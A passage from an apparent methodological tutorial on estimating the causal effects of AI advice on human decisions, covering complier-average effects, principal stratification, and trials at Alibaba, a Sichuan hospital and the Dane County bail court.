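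*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) reports a difference of 0.01 points, using a method that also accounted for the time of each death. The interval, −12.2 to 13.2, is wide enough to include the original difference of 13.1. The two reanalyses show that adjustment can remove most of a large bias, but the researchers had data on 39 characteristics from the start of the trial and repeated measurements of most of them every four months or every year. Unlike an evaluator of AI advice, they also knew what answer to expect.

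For a single recommendation, the evaluator needs to adjust only for what was already true when the person decided. Adjustment is harder when the person uses the advisor repeatedly. Suppose a programmer accepts an assistant's code in the first week and it causes bugs, which slow the project down and make the programmer less likely to accept code in the second week. The evaluator must adjust for the bugs because they affect later acceptance, but an ordinary regression that holds the number of bugs constant also leaves out of the estimate part of the harm that the first week's code did. Inverse-probability weighting avoids this by calculating a weight for each week from what had happened up to then and multiplying the weights together.

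### What the evaluator would have to record

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice is a useful first step. In the worked example, standardising on whether that answer matches the advice gives an effect of 8.5 points, and adding difficulty lowers it to 7.5. This is still far from 1.0 because neither factor explains why people accept some of the advice they disagree with and refuse the rest.

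Suppose the explanation is a warning sign that the doctor can see and the model cannot. If the doctor records it before seeing the advice, the cases might divide as follows:

| Recorded before the advice | Cases | Accepted | AI right when accepted | AI right when refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer matches the advice | 600 | 600 | 90% | no refusals |
| First answer differs, no warning sign | 170 | 120 | 80% | 80% |
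| First answer differs, warning sign | 230 | 30 | 30% | 30% |

Within each row, the AI is now equally accurate whether or not the doctor accepts its advice. Standardising gives 0.60 × 90% + 0.17 × 80% + 0.23 × 30% = 74.5%, so the estimated effect is 1.0 point, which is correct.

The doctor has to record the sign in every case. Software that prompts for a reason only when a doctor overrules the AI isn't enough, because the evaluator also needs to know which accepted cases had the sign. Depending on the setting, the evaluator might also need data on the doctor's confidence, experience with the tool and workload at the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that existing frameworks don't explain how to document the way people modified or accepted an AI's outputs.

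Even a complete record doesn't help if people almost never accept advice of a certain kind. In the last row of the table, 30 accepted cases represent 230, so each counts 7.7 times. If one of those 30 decisions had turned out differently, the estimate would move by 0.8 points, nearly as much as the effect itself. If doctors had refused the advice every time they saw the sign, the data would contain no information about what happens when they accept it in those cases, and weighting could not make up for that.

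The evaluator can use the same record to study better protocols than adopting all the advice. If doctors adopted the advice except when they saw the warning sign, they would be right in 540 + 136 + 161 = 837 cases, or 83.7%. The per-protocol effect would then be 10.2 points, compared with 1.0 for adopting everything. Cole and colleagues observe that each definition of a deviation gives a trial a separate per-protocol effect, and they recommend reporting several, from strict to lenient.

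## Complier-average effects: the effect on decisions that the advice changed

Statisticians call the effect of the advice where it changed the decision the complier-average causal effect (CACE), and economists call it the local average treatment effect (LATE). Estimating it requires some assumptions, but the only data needed are the results and match rates in the two arms of a randomised trial. Estimating the effect of following all the advice also requires a record of why people accept it. In the worked example, the CACE is 40 percentage points.

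### Deriving the estimator

If there are no reversed cases, the intention-to-treat (ITT) effect comes entirely from the moved ones, because the advice changes no other decisions:

ITT = 60% × 0 + 15% × 40 + 25% × 0 = 6.0 points

The evaluator doesn't know the 40 but can calculate the 15% by subtracting the match rate without the advice (60%) from the match rate with it (75%). The effect in the moved cases is then 6.0 / 0.15 = 40 points. In general:

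CACE = ITT effect / (match rate where Z = 1 − match rate where Z = 0)

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* uses the same subtraction for a hypothetical trial in which 10% of people take the treatment regardless of their assignment and 10% never take it. The other 80% are compliers, so dividing an ITT effect of 40 by 0.8 gives a complier effect of 50.

Imbens and Angrist (1994) defined the LATE as the average effect for people whose treatment depends on the assignment. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) sets out the assumptions under which the formula gives this effect. Without those assumptions, the result is only a ratio of two ITT effects.

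The same data show how accurate people were in the moved cases. In the advice arm, 645 decisions match the advice and are correct, compared with 540 in the control arm. The moved cases account for the difference of 105, so people who saw the advice were right in 105 of the 150 moved cases, or 70%. In the control arm, 195 decisions differ from the advice and are correct, compared with 150 in the advice arm. The difference of 45 means that people without the advice were right in 45 of the 150 moved cases, or 30%.

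*Canonical Research Designs IV* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2023) gives general formulas for these averages and for describing the compliers. In the earlier split, half the cases are easy and half are hard, and access changes 10% of decisions in the easy cases and 20% in the hard ones. Two thirds of the cases in which access changes the decision are therefore hard, although the evaluator can't identify any one of them.

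An evaluator might instead divide by the share of advised decisions that match the advice, which gives 6.0 / 0.75 = 8.0 points. This is the average effect in all accepted cases, including those where the advice changed nothing, so it is not the complier-average effect.

### Four assumptions

| Assumption | Meaning | Example of a failure | Estimate (true effect 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The two arms contain the same mix of cases | Staff steer easier cases into the advice arm | 53.3 points |
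| Relevance | Access changes uptake | People ignore all the advice | None, because the divisor is zero |
| Exclusion | Showing advice affects the result only through uptake | Reading and refusing advice spoils 20 results | 26.7 points |
| Monotonicity | Access never makes anyone less likely to adopt the advised decision | 50 agreeing cases become reversed | 20 points |

Random assignment provides independence as long as nobody interferes with it. In the first row, the steering gives the advice arm easier cases, on which people would have scored 75.5% unaided instead of 73.5%. This raises the measured ITT effect by 2.0 points, to 8.0, and dividing by 0.15 turns that 2.0-point error into a 13.3-point error in the complier-average effect.

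Relevance is the only assumption that the evaluator can check directly, by comparing match rates. But even when access does change uptake, a small change makes the estimate too imprecise to be useful. With 1,000 cases per arm, the 95% interval for the CACE is roughly 15 to 65 points. If access changed only 1.5% of decisions, the margin of error would be more than 250 points either way, although no effect can exceed 100 points. In the Dane County bail trial, the recommendation changed a net 5.6% of decisions, so the formula would multiply any error in the ITT effect by about 18.

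### When refused advice affects the result

The exclusion restriction can fail in the worked example if a decision counts as correct only when it comes in time, because the same decision can then be right in one arm and wrong in the other. Suppose that in 20 of the 250 refused cases, the doctor would have made the right decision promptly without the advice, but spends so long considering it that the decision comes too late. The advice arm then has 775 successes instead of 795, the ITT effect is 4.0 points, and the estimate is 26.7 points, although the effect in the moved cases is still 40.

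Goldsmith-Pinkham reproduces a formula from Angrist and colleagues for this error. In the terms of the worked example:

estimate = effect in moved cases + average direct effect in other cases × (share of other cases / share of moved cases)

The 20 spoiled results are 2.35% of the 850 cases that aren't moved, so the estimate is 40 − 2.35 × (85 / 15) = 26.7. The bias shrinks as the share of moved cases grows.

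Random assignment doesn't guarantee exclusion, as Imbens and Angrist noted. Goldsmith-Pinkham's example is the American draft lottery during the Vietnam War, which researchers have used to study how military service affects mortality. The lottery numbers were random, but a man with an unlucky number might stay in school or move to Canada to avoid the draft, and either choice could affect how long he lived even if he never served. Jones argues in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* that such direct effects are likely among always-takers and never-takers in some common settings. With AI advice, a doctor might take the AI's agreement as confirmation, stop examining the patient and miss a second illness.

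The evaluator can't determine the direct effects from the two arms' results alone, but can report a range for the CACE. If direct effects could change overall accuracy by up to 2 points in either direction, the CACE in the worked example lies between 26.7 and 53.3 points. *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* (Kédagni, Wu and Cui, 2024) develops bounds for trials in which the usual assumptions are in doubt.

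### A model of what people check after reading advice

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, September 2026) offers one theoretical explanation of how advice can change behaviour before anyone accepts or refuses it. In the paper's model, a person reads the advice, decides what else to check, and then acts. Checking takes effort, so the person does it only when the expected improvement in the decision is worth it. The advice changes what the person believes, and therefore which checks seem worthwhile.

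In one of their examples, a patient has a 30% chance of being low-risk, a 60% chance of having a condition that makes treatment harmful, and a 10% chance of being severely ill. Treatment is worth +1, −3 and +3 in these situations, respectively, and no treatment is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor orders tests, and the resulting decisions are worth 0.364 on average, before subtracting 0.244 for the cost of testing.

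Now the doctor gets an AI that identifies severely ill patients perfectly and does nothing else. The doctor treats every patient it flags. For the others, treatment is twice as likely to be harmful as helpful, and further tests no longer seem worth the effort, so the doctor neither tests nor treats them. The decisions are worth 10% × 3 = 0.300, which is 17.6% less than without AI. After subtracting effort, the doctor is still better off with the AI, at 0.300 compared with 0.120. The patients who are worse off are the low-risk ones whom the tests would have identified as suitable for treatment.

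This loss comes from changed treatment decisions, so it doesn't violate the exclusion restriction. The model also has no explicit step for refusing advice. But the same mechanism can affect refused cases. Suppose an AI suggests pneumonia, and the doctor orders an X-ray, finds no pneumonia and rejects the suggestion. The X-ray may have revealed heart failure that the doctor would otherwise have missed, or it may have delayed treatment by an hour. This is a refused case because the doctor would have decided against pneumonia in either arm, but showing the advice still changed the result.

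Chen, Lin and Huang also prove that, in their model, advice cannot lower the average quality of decisions if there are only two possible situations, such as having a disease or not. The exclusion restriction can still fail, because advice may improve decisions in refused cases, which would make the CACE estimate too large. They recommend recording follow-up tests, searches and record reviews alongside final decisions. If people in the two arms check the same things equally often, this source of bias is less of a concern.

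### When advice pushes people away

Monotonicity rules out reversed cases. Suppose 50 of the 600 agreeing cases become reversed, perhaps because an insistent alert irritates the doctor. The AI is right in 45 of them, so correct decisions in these cases fall from 45 to 5. Showing the advice now gains 60 correct decisions in the moved cases and loses 40 in the reversed ones, for an ITT effect of 2.0 points. The match rate with advice falls from 75% to 70%, so access raises uptake by 10 points. The estimate is therefore 2.0 / 0.10 = 20 points.

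This estimate is lower than the effect of following the advice in either group, which is 40 points in the moved cases and 80 in the reversed ones. De Chaisemartin (2017) explains that when there are defiers, the formula gives a weighted difference between the two effects, here 1.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 80, and that the result can be negative even if every effect is positive. With 90 reversed cases of this kind, the ITT effect would be −1.2 points, the change in uptake 6 points, and the estimate −20.

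De Chaisemartin shows that a weaker condition can replace monotonicity, so the estimate may still describe some of the compliers. In the example with 50 reversed cases, suppose that 50 of the moved cases also have an effect of 80 points. The two sets cancel out, and the estimate of 20 points is the correct average for the other 100 moved cases, but the evaluator doesn't know which 100 these are.

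Monotonicity is easier to defend when uptake means using a tool that only one arm has. Nobody in the control arm can use the tool, so access can't reduce its use. Both of the following trials define uptake this way. But this makes the exclusion restriction harder to defend, because people can learn from a tool's output without doing anything that counts as use.

### The Alibaba experiment

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied an AI assistant for customer service agents on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The assistant suggests a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, as text that the agent can send with one click, edit or ignore. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents, chosen at random. All had worked there for less than a year. The data cover about 2.56 million chats, including those from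 the four weeks before the experiment.

Agents with access sent a suggestion, edited or not, in 21.5% of their chats. The average over agent-days was 28.7%. This average weights quiet and busy days equally, and agents used the assistant less when they were handling many chats at once. About 18% of agents never used it, and 6% used it in every chat.

| Outcome | Effect of access (ITT) | Effect of use (LATE) | Effect of access on agents who never used it (95% interval) |
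|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% | +1.0% (−2.7% to +4.8%) |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% | −0.8% (−2.3% to +0.8%) |
| Customer rating, 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 | +0.039 (−0.020 to +0.098) |
| Dissatisfied customers | −1.2 points | −5.4 points | −1.1 points (−2.7 to +0.5) |
| Repeat contact within three days | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | 0.0 points (−0.6 to +0.6) |

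All the effects in the first two columns are statistically significant except those on repeat contacts. An average chat lasts 466 seconds, including 36 to identify the problem, so access to the assistant saved about 3 seconds of identification and 5 seconds overall. The assistant made service faster and customers slightly more satisfied, but they came back with the same problem just as often. Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's rules, which determine the solutions an agent may offer with or without AI.

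In the analysis of ratings, access raised the usage rate by 22.8 percentage points, so the same division as before gives a LATE of 0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184. Because usage is a rate here, this is the effect of going from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them. Few agents did that, so for most of them the figure is an extrapolation. As Angrist and Imbens (1995) showed in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, the estimate for a treatment that varies in intensity is a weighted average. Here it gives more weight to agents whose usage rose more. At Alibaba, an agent whose usage rose to 100% counts ten times as much as one whose usage rose to 10%.

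### Harm among the top performers

Ni and colleagues also divided agents into fifths by their average customer rating before the experiment:

| Earlier rating | Chats with a suggestion used | Change in rating, agents with access | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.80 | +0.81 | +2.14 |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | +0.26 | +0.19 | +0.64 |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | +0.14 | +0.08 | +0.32 |
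| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | +0.03 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Top fifth | 18.3% | −0.16 | −0.28 | −1.51 |

In the top fifth, access also raised the share of dissatisfied customers by 7.0 points and repeat contacts within three days by 0.9 points. The effects of actually using the assistant were 37.4 and 4.1 points. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted these agents' routines. Agents handle several chats at once, and those in the top fifth who used the assistant spent more time away from each chat and took 9.0% longer to respond. The share of their customers who returned within ten minutes was also 3.5 points higher. The researchers found no sign that top performers received worse suggestions or followed them less selectively.

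The harm may be smaller than it looks. Agents had about 37 ratings each before the experiment, so luck alone would typically shift an agent's average by 0.3 points. Some agents in the top fifth had been lucky, and their ratings would have fallen anyway. Ni and colleagues say they compared agents with control agents from the same fifth, which would remove this regression to the mean. But their results list only day effects shared by all agents, with no separate trend for each fifth. In every fifth, the estimated effect of access is also within 0.13 points of the raw change among agents who had the assistant. If control agents drifted towards the average too, a comparison within each fifth should have removed much more of the change at the top and bottom.

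The estimated effect of use in the lowest fifth is hard to believe for the same reason. It implies that agents with an average rating of 2.2 could reach 4.3, above the top fifth's earlier average of 4.0, by using the assistant in every chat. A table of the control agents' rating changes in each fifth would show how much of this pattern is due to the assistant.

### What the never-users can show

Ni and colleagues tested the exclusion restriction, the assumption that access affects outcomes only through use, on agents who had access but never used a suggestion. If the assumption holds, access should have no effect on these agents. The researchers found no statistically significant effects on them and take this as support for the assumption.

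The test is convincing for identification time. Access cut it by 7.9% overall, while the interval for never-users runs from a 2.7% reduction to a 4.8% increase. For ratings, the estimate for never-users (+0.039) is almost the same as the effect on all agents with access (+0.042), and its interval includes both zero and the whole effect. If access itself raised every agent's rating by 0.039, only 0.003 would come from use, and the effect of use would be about 0.01 instead of 0.18. The figures for dissatisfaction and chat length have the same problem, so failing to find a direct effect on these three outcomes is weak evidence that there isn't one.

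The comparison is also not fully randomised, because nobody can tell which control agents would never have used the assistant. The comparison group therefore includes would-be users, and the estimate relies on never-users' ratings following the same trend as everyone else's.

Even a precise null result for never-users would leave out the most important cases, in which an agent reads a suggestion but doesn't use it. Never-users may have ignored the suggestion box altogether, but an agent who used it in 30% of chats probably read it in many of the others. That agent might read "refund delayed", reply in their own words and skip checking the order history. Alibaba's logs would record no use, although the suggestion affected the conversation. A better test would record whether the agent looked at the suggestion, or hide suggestions in randomly chosen chats for agents who normally have them.

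### A chatbot for hospital patients

In *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the patient reads the advice and the doctor makes the prescribing decision. In June 2025, a public hospital in Sichuan, China, gave a chatbot link to a random half of the patients who booked online with participating doctors, so that they could describe their symptoms and ask questions before the visit. Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits with access (17.1%), and nobody in the control group could use it.

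The chatbot's advice favored diagnostic tests over medication. It recommended tests without reservation in 94.5% of the replies that mentioned them, but attached warnings to 69.7% of its mentions of general medication and 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with any prescription | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Visits with a diagnostic test | +2.7 points | +16 points |
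| Return visits within two weeks | −1.2 points | −7.0 points |

The effects of use are nearly six times as large because 1 / 0.171 = 5.8. The effect on return visits is only marginally significant, and dividing it by 0.171 makes it larger but no more certain. The trial did not measure whether each prescription or test was appropriate, so we can't tell from these figures whether the changes in care were improvements.

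Uptake here means using the chatbot, so a patient who asked it a question and disregarded the answer is still a complier. The 27-point reduction is therefore the effect of talking to the chatbot, not of following its recommendations. It also applies to a group that differs from other patients, since younger patients, men, employed people and first-time visitors were more likely to use the chatbot. If the other 83% responded half as strongly, getting everyone to use it would reduce prescriptions by about 16 points.

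The low take-up makes the exclusion restriction particularly important. The hospital sent patients a message encouraging them to use the tool, and some might have responded by looking up their symptoms elsewhere. If the link and message changed prescriptions by 1 point among non-users, the estimated effect of use would be off by 4.8 points. The trial provides evidence against another possible problem, that doctors changed how they treated everyone. Patients without access fared much the same whether or not their doctor also saw patients who had it.

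### Why a CACE doesn't describe everyone, or the model

The CACE of 40 points is much larger than the 1.0 point gained by adopting all the advice because it leaves out the refused cases. In *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Theory and Practice*, Angrist calls extrapolating from a LATE to the whole population "inherently speculative", because it requires an assumption about how similar the groups are. That assumption is especially doubtful for AI advice, since people refuse advice when they think it is wrong.

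The CACE isn't a property of the model either. The following table keeps the AI and the unaided accuracy of the worked example and changes only how people respond to the advice:

| How people respond | Decisions changed | ITT effect | CACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 15% | 6.0 points | 40 points |
| More sceptically, with the same judgement | 5% | 2.0 points | 40 points |
| They follow all the advice | 40% | 1.0 point | 2.5 points |
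| They switch only when the AI is right | 20.5% | 20.5 points | 100 points |

If a vendor reported a CACE of 100 points, it would mean that users changed their decisions only when the advice corrected a mistake. The model could still give wrong advice. Two trials can have different CACEs even if the person, the AI and the pair each have the same accuracy in both trials. In the first section's alternative table, for example, the CACE is 20 points.

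The average can also combine different kinds of use. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly allowed some of 211 undergraduates to use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay. About 70% of the students given access used it. Access raised scores on an immediate unaided test by 7.2 percentage points and on another a week later by 3.9. Dividing by 0.70 gives effects of about 10 and 6 points for students who used AI because they were given access. But among users whose ChatGPT logs the researchers classified, 61% worked with AI mainly as a tutor, 9% mainly had it do the work, and 27% did both. Those who had AI do the work submitted better essays at first, but had no advantage when they wrote without it a week later. Students chose how to use AI, so these differences aren't causal estimates, but a tutoring company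 shouldn't assume that the average effect applies to both kinds of use.

Economists disagree about how useful a LATE is. Critics object that it describes a group defined by its own choices, which may not be the group a policy would affect. Defenders reply that a reliable answer about some people is better than an unreliable one about everyone, which Goldsmith-Pinkham summarises as "better LATE than never". For AI advice, the CACE is a good measure of whether the tool's actual influence helps, but it predicts the effect of more influence poorly. Suppose coaching persuades the doctors in the worked example to accept the advice in 50 typical refused cases. The AI is right in only 20 of these cases and the doctors are right in 30, so the ITT effect would fall to 5.0 points. Applying the CACE of 40 points to the same cases would wrongly predict 20 more correct decisions and an ITT effect of 8.0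 points.

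## Principal stratification: grouping cases by how the person would respond

The complier-average effect covers only the 150 moved cases in the worked example. An evaluator may also want to know what the advice did in the other 850, such as whether reading it delayed doctors who then refused it. Principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin named in 2002, is a general method for such questions. It groups cases by how the person would respond under every condition and compares results within each group, called a principal stratum.

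Grouping cases by what the person actually did, as the naive per-protocol comparisons do, is misleading because the advice changes which cases are in each group. A case's stratum depends on both D(0) and D(1), so the coin toss can't change it, just as it can't change the patient's age. Any comparison of potential outcomes within a stratum is therefore a causal effect, as the lecture slides *Principal Stratification* explain.

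The CACE is the effect in one stratum. To calculate it, the evaluator assumes that the advice has no effect in agreeing and refused cases (the exclusion restriction). Principal stratification lets the evaluator drop that assumption and study the effects in those cases too.

The method can also handle results that exist only in some cases. In METR's second experiment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when AI was forbidden, and an unfinished task has no completion time. Suppose developers finish all of 100 tasks with AI, in three hours on average, but only 80 without it, in four hours on average. The averages differ by one hour, but the average with AI includes about 20 tasks that developers would have abandoned without it. If those took seven hours each with AI, the other 80 took two hours on average, so AI saved an average of two hours on the tasks that developers would have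 finished either way.

### Separating the mixed groups

The evaluator sees four groups of cases, and each can contain two strata:

| Observed group | Possible strata | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown, decision matches | Agreeing, moved | 750 | 645 |
| Advice shown, decision differs | Refused, reversed | 250 | 150 |
| Advice hidden, decision matches | Agreeing, reversed | 600 | 540 |
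| Advice hidden, decision differs | Moved, refused | 400 | 195 |

*Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (2026) describes the same mixing in drug trials. If we assume there are no reversed cases (monotonicity), each of the two middle groups contains only one stratum. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes this assumption for a trial of remote care for older people, where it means that the care never causes a death.

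Under monotonicity, the evaluator can work out the size of each stratum, but still has to divide the correct decisions between the strata in the two mixed groups. Suppose that late decisions count as wrong, so the advice could change the result even where the doctor refuses it. With the advice, 150 of the 250 refused cases are correct. Without it, the refused cases are mixed with the 150 moved cases, and 195 of these 400 cases are correct. The refused cases could include all 195 correct decisions, and must include at least 45 because the moved cases can account for at most 150. Showing the advice therefore changed accuracy in the refused cases by between −18 and +42 percentage points. The true effect in the worked example is zero. Doing the calculation separately for the easy and hard cases from the per-protocol section, then combining the results, narrows the range only to −18 to +40.

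To get a single number, researchers often assume principal ignorability, which means that among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the strata in a mixed group would have the same average result. When unadvised doctors differ from the hidden advice, they are right in 45% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. Applying these rates to the 50 easy and 200 hard refused cases gives an unaided accuracy of 49%, compared with 60% when doctors see the advice. The doctors therefore appear to gain 11 points from advice they refused, while the estimated effect in the moved cases falls from 40 points to 32.

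The assumption fails here because doctors can tell good advice from bad in ways that the labels "easy" and "hard" don't capture. The evaluator can't detect this from the arm totals, which are equally consistent with the right and wrong answers. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) gives this as the reason to calculate how far the estimate could move if the assumption were false. *Beyond principal ignorability* (2026) makes this calculation for trials where monotonicity may also fail.

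Some drug trials rely on even stronger assumptions. In *Chasing Shadows*, Vansteelandt and Van Lancker (2024) criticise two of them. The first is that similar patients have the same results whether or not they take their medicine as prescribed, which can't generally be true if the medicine works. The second is that, among similar patients, a patient's response in one arm is unrelated to their response in the other. Under the second assumption, and without adjustment for difficulty, the match rates of 60% and 75% in the worked example would imply 450 agreeing, 300 moved, 100 refused and 150 reversed cases. But this assumption would be false if doctors ignored the advice completely, because D(0) and D(1) would then be identical.

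Instead of assuming principal ignorability, researchers often use a statistical model of the results in each stratum, a strategy examined in *Partial identification of principal causal effects under violations of principal ignorability* (2024). But when the result is just correct or incorrect, the model is hard to check against the data.

Recording the doctor's answer before and after the advice removes much of the guesswork, although asking for a first answer may change how people respond. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 21 used a before-and-after design. In court data, the selective labels problem would remain even with both answers recorded.

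### How the Dane County trial worked

In the Dane County bail trial, a court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Other staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case and gave the judge a printout if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't see the next number, so they couldn't steer cases into one arm. The printout contained the risk scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age they were based on. The scores don't use race or gender.

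The county assigned cases this way for about 30 months from mid-2017. The data below cover 1,891 people arrested in the first 12 months, each followed for a year. They include only each person's first hearing in the trial. The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report show how often the judge agreed with each kind of recommendation:

| Recommendation | Agreement when hidden | Agreement when shown | Difference (95% interval) |
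|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) | +3.4 points (−0.4 to 7.2) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 points (0.8 to 15.8) |
| All | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) | +5.6 points (1.7 to 9.6) |

The judge set cash bail in 25.2% of hearings without the recommendation and in 25.6% with it. The two rates are nearly equal because the recommendation moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it. An evaluator who looked only at the bail rate would have missed the recommendation's influence.

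Closer agreement is an improvement only if the judge became stricter with the right people. Who the right people are depends on what each person would do if released, so a different set of strata is more useful here.

### Strata based on what the arrested person would do

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, group cases by how the arrested person would respond to the judge's decision. For new crimes, the strata are:

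| Stratum | On a signature bond | On cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime |
| Risky | New crime | New crime |

They repeat the analysis for missed court dates and for new violent crimes. Within each stratum, they estimate how showing the score changed the judge's decisions. A helpful score would make the judge stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones. In risky cases, the best decision depends on how much weight one gives to the downsides of holding someone.

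The analysis makes four assumptions:

- The assignment of the score is effectively random.
- The score affects the arrested person's behaviour only through the bail decision.
- Stricter bail never makes anyone more likely to offend or miss court. This could fail if raising the money puts someone under financial strain and leads them to commit a crime.
- Among people with the same recorded characteristics and in the same arm, the judge's decision is unrelated to how they would behave. This could fail if a defence lawyer tells the judge about a job or family that the researchers have no record of.

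The trial's design guarantees the first assumption and makes the second plausible. Adding the third lets Imai and colleagues derive ranges for the effects. Applying their formulas to the counts for new crimes, and treating any amount of cash bail as one decision, gives an effect on cash bail of −0.9 to −1.3 points in safe cases and +1.6 to +100 points in preventable ones. The first range is narrow because more than half of all people received a signature bond and committed no new crime, so safe cases make up at least 53% of all cases. The second is wide because preventable cases could make up from 0.7% to 41%.

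These ranges don't account for chance, which could reverse the direction of both effects. People committed new crimes in 28.0% of cases where the judge had no score and in 27.3% of cases where the judge had one, a difference chance could easily produce.

The fourth assumption narrows the ranges to single estimates. Suppose that, among people with the same age and record, 30% commit a new crime on a signature bond and 10% on cash bail. Then 10% are risky, 20% preventable and 70% safe. Researchers can use these percentages, called principal scores, as weights when comparing the judge's decisions in the two arms, so that a person with a 20% chance of being preventable counts twice as much as one with a 10% chance. If a calculated percentage is clearly negative, the third or fourth assumption must be wrong.

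The main analysis uses a Bayesian model and three levels of bail: a signature bond, cash bail up to about $1,000, and cash bail above that. This splits the preventable stratum in two, and "easily preventable" cases are those that need only the smaller cash amount. The simpler weighting method gave broadly the same results with more uncertainty.

To test how much their results depend on the fourth assumption, Imai and colleagues added a correlation between the unrecorded influences on the judge's decision and those on the person's behaviour. A correlation of zero means the assumption holds. They tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, and the results changed little overall, but the estimates for women became very uncertain at the higher values. Nobody knows the true correlation, so this shows only that the overall results are robust to a moderate violation.

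### What the score changed

For missed court dates, Imai and colleagues estimate that 67% of cases were safe, 6% easily preventable, 7% preventable and 20% risky. For new violent crimes, more than 90% were safe. Showing the score had little effect on the judge's decisions in any stratum for missed court dates or new crimes. For violent crimes, it may have made decisions somewhat harsher outside the safe stratum, but the evidence is inconclusive.

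The effects were small and differed by sex. For women, the score seemed to make signature bonds more likely in every stratum, so it didn't help the judge distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones. For men, it seemed to make decisions harsher in the cases with a risk of violent crime and leave the safe cases nearly unchanged, which is what a useful score should do.

The finding for women rests on few cases. In the raw counts, about 21% of white women had to pay cash bail in both arms. Among non-white women, 17 of 81 had to pay it without the score and 6 of 73 with it. So almost all of the difference for women comes from 154 people, a group the researchers considered too small to analyse separately. Since they also compared groups by race and age, one difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

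Imai and colleagues call a judge fair if people in the same stratum receive the same decisions on average, whatever their sex or race. Even without the score, the judge seemed more likely to require cash bail from men than from women in the same stratum. The score appeared to widen this gap, and the increase was statistically significant for violent crimes outside the safe stratum. The score had no significant effect on the gap between white and non-white men.

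The strata also provide a way to judge the recommendation itself. Imai and colleagues assign a cost c₀ to a bad outcome and c₁ to an unnecessarily harsh decision, and count a bad outcome prevented by the mildest sufficient decision as worth 1. With only two possible decisions, their formula favours cash bail when

(share preventable) × (1 + c₀) > (share safe) × c₁

In the group with 20% preventable and 70% safe cases, with c₁ set to 1, cash bail is worthwhile only if c₀ exceeds 2.5. In the actual data, a signature bond was the better choice for the vast majority of people unless a bad outcome was considered much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. The recommendations may therefore have been too severe.

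### Objections to invisible groups

In *Principal Stratification* (2011), Pearl distinguishes four uses of strata. He accepts three of them: classifying cases, approximating an effect in the whole population, and answering a question that is really about one stratum. He objects to the fourth, in which researchers study effects within strata simply because the framework provides them, and neglect the question that matters for policy.

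For example, a hospital may want to know how much of a tool's effect comes from making doctors look more carefully, apart from any change in their decisions. Principal stratification isolates this effect only in cases where the doctor would make the same decision with or without the tool. The analysis leaves out cases where the tool changes the decision, even though it may also make doctors look more carefully in those cases.

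Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, go further and argue that a stratum is imaginary unless some real, measurable feature of a case determines how the person would respond.

The objection is serious for AI advice because people are inconsistent. Suppose all 1,000 cases were alike, and a doctor's decision, which varied with mood, matched the advice 60% of the time when the doctor hadn't seen it and 75% when the doctor had. The match rates would be the same as in the worked example and the 15-point increase would still be real, but no particular 150 cases would be the ones the advice moved.

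Supporters can reply that some questions are about such groups. *Commentary on "Principal Stratification – a Goal or a Tool?"*, by researchers who work on vaccine trials, defends some uses of strata for studying what happens to people who become infected. A vaccine may change who becomes infected, so the infected people in the two arms aren't comparable. Dawid and Didelez concede that compliers, if they exist, could be of direct interest, since doctors can encourage patients to take a drug but can't force them. Similarly, a hospital can encourage its doctors to follow an AI's advice but can't force them.

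In the bail trial, the strata match the judge's goal of preventing crime without detaining harmless people. The judge can't identify the safe cases in advance either, but a county can still use an estimate of how the score affects them as a group.

The reliance on untestable assumptions is harder to defend. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that no real experiment could falsify some of them, because they concern one person's responses under two conditions at once. For this reason, Vansteelandt and Van Lancker recommend choosing an estimand partly by how plausible its assumptions are. Ben-Michael and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier analysis, made such a choice when they reanalyzed the bail data. They considered only what each person would do on a signature bond. This let them drop the third and fourth assumptions, but they could no longer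 separate preventable cases from risky ones.

### When the advice changes, so do the strata

Strata are fixed only for a given advisor. McLaughlin and Spiess write the decision that follows a recommendation r as D_f(r), where f is the whole rule that turns case data into recommendations. The subscript f is needed because people interpret each recommendation in light of the others the rule makes. A manager will take "hire this applicant" less seriously from software that recommends everybody than from software that recommends a few. The response can also depend on the interface, the explanation of the rule and the manager's experience with it.

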